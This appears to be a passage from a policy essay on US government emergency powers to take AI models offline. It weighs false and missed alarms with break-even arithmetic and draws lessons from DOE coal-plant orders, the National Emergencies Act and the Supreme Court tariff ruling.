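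In 2024, Wasil and colleagues made ten proposals for the United States. Several would give officials earlier warning: regular interviews with developers' employees, a hotline staffed by people who can recognize an AI emergency, and resident inspectors. To improve the response, they proposed an AI emergency unit, written plans with defined triggers, regular drills, a clear division of responsibilities between agencies, and better protection for model weights. They also proposed training more officials and setting up a quick way for governments to warn one another.

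The hotline may be the best value, because a phone number costs almost nothing compared with a team of inspectors. In the scenario about a system that speeds up AI research, some employees see the danger but don't know whom in government to tell. A hotline would work only if the people answering it could reach someone with the authority to act and callers had legal protection.

The proposals come from invented scenarios, chosen because they were plausible, so the scenarios can't show how well the measures would work. But events in 2026 support several of the proposals. IFP recounts that after Anthropic released an earlier Mythos model, the White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an improvised meeting. Weeks later, the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, still had no access to the model. CISA would also carry out shutdowns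 under the AI Kill Switch Act.

Responsibility for the June order was similarly unclear. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but Transformer describes a struggle for influence among the Treasury Secretary, the White House chief of staff, business leaders and others.

In January 2025 CISA published a playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents, based on two tabletop exercises it held with companies and other agencies in 2024. The playbook covers voluntary cooperation but not who may order a model offline. CAISI could help companies add AI emergencies to their standard incident procedures, but IFP estimates that CAISI would lack the capacity even with $26 million a year, about what the administration requested.

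A more useful drill would begin with a Friday evening call to the hotline reporting that someone had stolen a model's weights. The organizers would measure how long it took to reach an official who could decide what to do, to cut off every copy the developer and its cloud partners controlled, and to get a hospital working with another model. They should make some reports false so that officials also practice deciding not to act.

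## Safeguards against overuse

An official with an emergency power can err by issuing an order against something that wasn't dangerous (a false alarm) or by failing to stop a danger they could have stopped (a missed alarm).

False alarms and missed alarms hurt different people. A company that loses its product to a false alarm knows at once, and it has lawyers and lobbyists to complain for it. The victims of a missed alarm usually don't know beforehand that they are at risk, so nobody lobbies for them. This imbalance pushes officials to wait, as it did at Davis-Besse, where they dropped a shutdown order that the plant's owner opposed.

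A written warning can turn pressure not to act into pressure to act, because investigators will find the warning if officials ignore it and people die. If officials issue an order and nothing happens, they can say that it worked, and it is hard to prove them wrong.

### When an order is worth its cost

A simple break-even rule helps weigh the two mistakes. Officials should act when the probability of harm, multiplied by the loss the order would avert, exceeds the cost of the order.

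In an example with invented numbers, somebody reports that a new model helps criminals break into company networks. Taking the model offline for ten days while testers check the report would cost the developer and its customers $1 billion. If the report is true, this would prevent $2 billion of damage. The break-even probability is $1 billion divided by $2 billion, or 50%, so the model should go offline during the tests only if the report is more likely true than false.

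Now suppose the report is that the model explains how to make a dangerous virus. Taking the model offline on the eleventh day would not take the instructions back from anyone who already had them, so the loss includes whatever that person does later. If that comes to $25 billion, the break-even probability is only 4%, so officials should act even on a report that is probably false. If they acted on 25 such reports, each with a 4% chance of being true, about 24 of the orders would be false alarms, but together they would still break even. It would therefore be unfair to judge officials only by how often they are right.

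The rule counts only the loss that the order would avert. If other models gave the same instructions, an order against one of them might avert a tenth of the damage, and the break-even probability would rise to 40%. The order can also do irreversible harm, for example if a start-up goes bankrupt while its model is offline.

The rule is easy to abuse when the possible loss is enormous. An official who fears $10 trillion of damage would need a probability of only one in 10,000 to justify the same order, and nobody can tell that from one in a million. A law must therefore also require a minimum of evidence, such as a test result that others can check.

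### Ninety days at a time

Time limits are the most common safeguard, but the Energy Department has recently shown that they can do little to prevent overuse. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the department order a power plant to run during a war or in an emergency such as a sudden shortage of electricity. If an order may conflict with environmental law, it can last only 90 days, but the department may renew it.

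Officials used to invoke this power rarely. POWER's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders* cites a count of 20 events from 2000 to June 2025, 11 of them weather-related.

The J.H. Campbell plant is an old coal plant in Michigan. Its main owner, Consumers Energy, planned to close it on May 31, 2025. Michigan's regulators and MISO, which coordinates the electricity grid in 15 states, had approved the plan. Days before the closure, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered the plant to stay available, although MISO had not asked him to. He has since renewed the order six times. According to the Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026), the seventh order runs until February 12, 2027, more than 20 months after the planned closure.

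The department can argue that closing a plant is hard to reverse once the utility has let the staff go. Michigan Public's *Michigan coal power plant, set to close more than a year ago* (2026) quotes the department's claim that the plant has been "critical" and has run regularly when demand was high. But regular use doesn't show that customers would have lost power without the plant, since Consumers Energy had arranged replacements.

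Three states and a group of environmental organizations sued over the first order. At the hearing in May 2026, a judge asked the government's lawyer what limited the Secretary's discretion. The lawyer replied that an order needed substantial evidence. The evidence he cited included a report that the department wrote after it began issuing the orders, according to Inside Climate News.

On September 11 the D.C. Circuit judges ruled unanimously against the department in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). Judge Pillard wrote that section 202(c) requires a risk of substantial harm from too little electricity, and that the risk must call for immediate action by the department rather than by the states. The ruling came almost 13 months after the order in question had expired. The department's internal review was also too slow. Its *Order Addressing Arguments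 Raised on Rehearing* (2026) answered objections to the second order two months after that order had expired.

The department asked the full court to rehear the case. A coalition led by West Virginia supports the request and argues that the ruling limits the department "at a hard moment for the grid", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*. On November 13, before the court had answered, Wright renewed the order again. Associated Press' *Defying court order, Trump admin again forces Michigan coal plant to stay* (2026) treats this as defiance. The judges had set aside only the first order, but their reasoning seems to apply to the seventh as well.

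So the 90-day limit has made the department repeat its finding but not reconsider it. In *SEC v. Sloan*, the Supreme Court stopped a similar chain of trading suspensions because securities law did not allow renewals on the same facts. The Federal Power Act does allow renewals, and so would the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require a fresh finding, but that would help only if someone other than the Secretary had to agree with it.

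The Energy Department's other emergency orders suggest that an outsider who understands the system and has no stake in the Secretary's policy is a useful check on whether an emergency is real. When grid operators ask for help, the orders usually last a few days. PJM, which runs the grid in Pennsylvania and neighboring states, applied for one on September 16, 2026, and it expired on September 18. The orders that are renewed again and again are mostly for plants that their owners wanted to close. For an AI model, independent testers could provide this check at the first renewal.

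### Emergencies that outlive their cause

Congress has tried to control emergencies through the National Emergencies Act of 1976. According to Little's article for History.com, a Senate committee had found three years earlier that four outdated national emergencies were still in effect, the oldest dating from the banking crisis of 1933.

The Act ended all four and required presidents to announce any new emergency publicly. An emergency now lapses after a year unless the president renews it. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* points out that the Act doesn't define the powers a declaration makes available, which are spread across many other laws.

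Renewal soon became routine. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (June 2026) lists 33 emergencies that presidents declared between 1979 and September 2001, nine of which were still being renewed. The oldest began during the Iran hostage crisis in November 1979. Another, from August 2001, kept export controls in force after the law behind them had lapsed. Congress passed a permanent replacement in 2018, but presidents have continued to renew the emergency.

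A long emergency isn't necessarily an abuse. Most of these nine emergencies support sanctions, which many members of Congress would vote for anyway. Presidents have also ended others, such as the one over apartheid in South Africa. But lawmakers seldom had to decide whether an emergency should continue.

Congress also lost its best tool for ending emergencies. The original National Emergencies Act let the House and Senate end one without the president's signature, but in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't overrule the executive that way. Congress now has to pass a law, which the president can veto, so in practice it needs two-thirds of both chambers. In 2019 both chambers voted to end President Trump's emergency at the southern border, and he vetoed the resolution.

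Earlier presidents were restrained mostly by custom. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) finds surprisingly little abuse before 2019, apart from some uses of economic sanctions. Presidents declared about seven emergencies per four-year term between 1981 and early 2025, according to a New York Times analysis in The Spokesman-Review, and Trump has far exceeded that pace in his second term. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) quotes Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

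A common reform proposal would reverse the default by ending an emergency after 30 days unless Congress voted to continue it. This makes sense for a national emergency but would work badly for an order against one AI model, because the developer and its competitors would lobby over every vote. Congress would do better to decide every few years whether to renew the power to issue such orders. Rasser would combine such a sunset with a GAO review, which would at least give lawmakers a record of how officials had used the power.

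### The tariff ruling

Courts have set firmer limits than Congress. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat "regulate" imports, among other things. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits and used the Act to impose tariffs on goods from every trading partner. The rate on most Chinese goods reached 145% at one point.

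On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the Act does not authorize tariffs. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and the Act's long list of presidential powers doesn't mention tariffs or duties. The government could not name any other law in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax. The Act also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids taxing, so the government's reading would have made part of the Act unconstitutional.

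Chief Justice Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts assume that Congress would not grant a very important power in vague words. Roberts wrote that emergency laws are no exception, and he found it telling that no president had used the Act for tariffs in half a century. But only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion. The other three justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the Act was enough to decide the case, so a majority of the Court hasn't decided how the doctrine applies to emergency powers.

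The justices ruled on what the Act allows, not on whether drugs or trade deficits were really an emergency. Judges are generally more comfortable deciding what a law means than how dangerous something is, so a vague old law is a risky basis for taking an AI model offline. Rasser argues that if courts extend the doctrine to AI, only clear authorization from Congress will last.

If Congress clearly gave an official the power to stop a model, a developer would lose the easiest argument against an order, that the official lacked the authority to issue it. The developer would have to dispute the evidence instead, and judges tend to defer to officials on evidence. Congress should therefore write the limits on the power into the same law that grants it.

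### Whether a court may pause an order

Some laws stop judges from suspending an emergency order at first. This is sensible because a judge with one afternoon to weigh conflicting expert testimony may well get it wrong. If the judge wrongly pauses the order and the harm is irreversible, no later ruling can repair it.

But a long ban on review, like the one covering the FRONTIER Act's provisional orders, encourages officials to act on weak evidence. The tariff case also suggests that judges are less hasty than the argument assumes. Two small companies won an early injunction, but it was put on hold while the government appealed, according to the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. The tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court ruled, about a year after the first of them. The government can refund tariffs with interest, but it can't restore the customers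 a developer loses because of an order.

Banning judges from pausing an order would thus prevent few mistakes, while leaving companies without a quick remedy against an order that is plainly illegal. Any ban should therefore be short, with an exception for orders that clearly exceed the law or punish a company for what it has said. Once the ban ends, the judge should be able to narrow an order as well as pause it, for example by letting hospitals use the model again while the case continues.

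### Public reasons and outside checks

Wright still renewed his orders despite having to give written reasons, but the states could challenge those reasons in court. Because each order had to describe the emergency, the judges could compare the description with the law and find that it did not meet the law's requirements. Londoño argues that publishing reasons lets scientists and companies point out mistakes, and that officials who expect this are more careful.

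Publishing everything about a flaw in an AI model could help attackers, so an agency could give its full reasons for an emergency order only to the developer and the court. Within a few days, it could publish a version that names the kind of danger, the tests behind the finding and the conditions for lifting the order.

Rasser would require an independently validated finding for any restriction to continue, which would make the government's reasons more convincing. He puts the burden of proof on the government throughout, and an order would lapse if officials missed a deadline. He would also have several accredited testers compete, fund the agency from the federal budget instead of industry fees, and give its leaders fixed, staggered terms. The fixed terms matter most at present, because the Commerce Secretary can dismiss the head of CAISI at will and would probably issue the orders.

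Independent testers can also be wrong, or depend on developers for work. And a check is weak if officials can ignore it. In the Campbell case, Michigan's regulators and MISO had both examined the closure plan before Wright overrode it. The testers' view should therefore be binding at some point. For example, the Secretary could act alone at first but need the testers' agreement to keep an order in force after 30 days.

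### Choosing the smaller order

Break-even arithmetic also explains why graded remedies are valuable. Suppose the report in the invented virus example has a 10% chance of being true.

| | New filter | Full shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the order | $50 million | $1 billion |
| Loss averted if the report is true | $20 billion | $25 billion |
| Expected loss averted at 10% | $2 billion | $2.5 billion |
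| Expected gain after costs | $1.95 billion | $1.5 billion |

Both measures are better than doing nothing, so an official who considered only a shutdown would order one. But the filter is the better choice. Compared with the filter, the shutdown costs another $950 million to avert another $5 billion, which is worthwhile only if the probability is above 19%. An order can therefore pass the break-even test and still be much too broad.

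The comparison depends on how well the filter works. If it would avert only $10 billion of the loss, the shutdown would be better in this example. Officials may not know on the first day how well the filter works, so a short shutdown while testers try it may be the best start.

### Who pays for a mistake

Walton (2026) reports in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* that keeping the Campbell plant open has cost its owner, Consumers Energy, more than $300 million. The company wants to recover its costs from electricity customers, and a federal regulator is deciding how to divide them. The Energy Department, which ordered the plant to stay open, doesn't expect to pay these costs, so it has little financial reason to stop issuing the orders.

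If an agency had to pay for every false alarm out of its own budget, it would become too reluctant to issue orders, since even justified orders can mostly be false alarms (24 out of 25 in the virus example). But it also seems unfair to make one honest developer bear the whole cost of protecting everybody else. A developer that expects this also has a reason to keep quiet about alarming test results.

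Congress could create a fund, paid for by all large developers, to cover part of a developer's documented losses when an order was reasonable but the danger turned out not to exist, provided that the developer had reported honestly. If officials lacked adequate evidence when they issued the order, the agency itself should pay. Developers that caused the danger by skipping required tests should get nothing.

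Penalties for bad faith need similar care. In 1908 the Supreme Court could rely on the threat of lawsuits against food inspectors personally, but federal officials today are largely immune from such suits for damages. Restoring personal liability would also frighten honest officials, especially when they ought to act on a 4% chance. It would be safer to punish only clear dishonesty, such as knowingly making false statements in an order or hiding test results that contradict it.

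The same penalty should apply to a company that knowingly gives the government a false warning about a competitor. Rasser complains that outcomes now depend on "which chief executive has which secretary's cell phone number". A public log of who contacted officials before an order would make favoritism easier to detect. Londoño adds that the danger of retaliation is particularly high for AI because models produce speech that a government may dislike.

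### Whether safeguards cost too much time

All these protections take time, and some emergencies allow very little. In the virus example, suppose again that the report has a 10% chance of being true and that the risk is spread evenly over ten days. Each day of waiting then adds $250 million of expected loss and saves $100 million in shutdown costs, so a day spent checking the report costs a net $150 million. That may be worth paying if the check could prevent a billion-dollar mistake. But if a thief is copying a model's weights, nearly all the loss may come in the first two hours. Requiring a second signature or a consultation with another department could then delay the order until it is useless.

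Unclear powers also cause delay. At Davis-Besse, the nuclear regulator's staff bargained for weeks without clear guidance, whereas the rescue of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors followed a written procedure and took a weekend.

The June order is a counterexample, since officials needed only about a day to act under a doubtful legal theory. Harvard Law Review examines the alternatives to export law and finds them no better. For instance, emergency sanctions law excludes "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. Unclear law therefore mainly holds back cautious officials, who might have spent days looking for a safer legal basis after receiving that advice, while bolder ones could act at once and let the courts decide whether the action was legal.

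Most safeguards, including independent tests, a hearing and compensation, can also come after the order, so they don't slow the first decision. Before acting, an official needs only to identify the danger, the evidence and the narrowest measure that would work. During a theft of model weights, the official could do this by phone, as the FDA can when it halts a drug trial, and sign a written version the next day.
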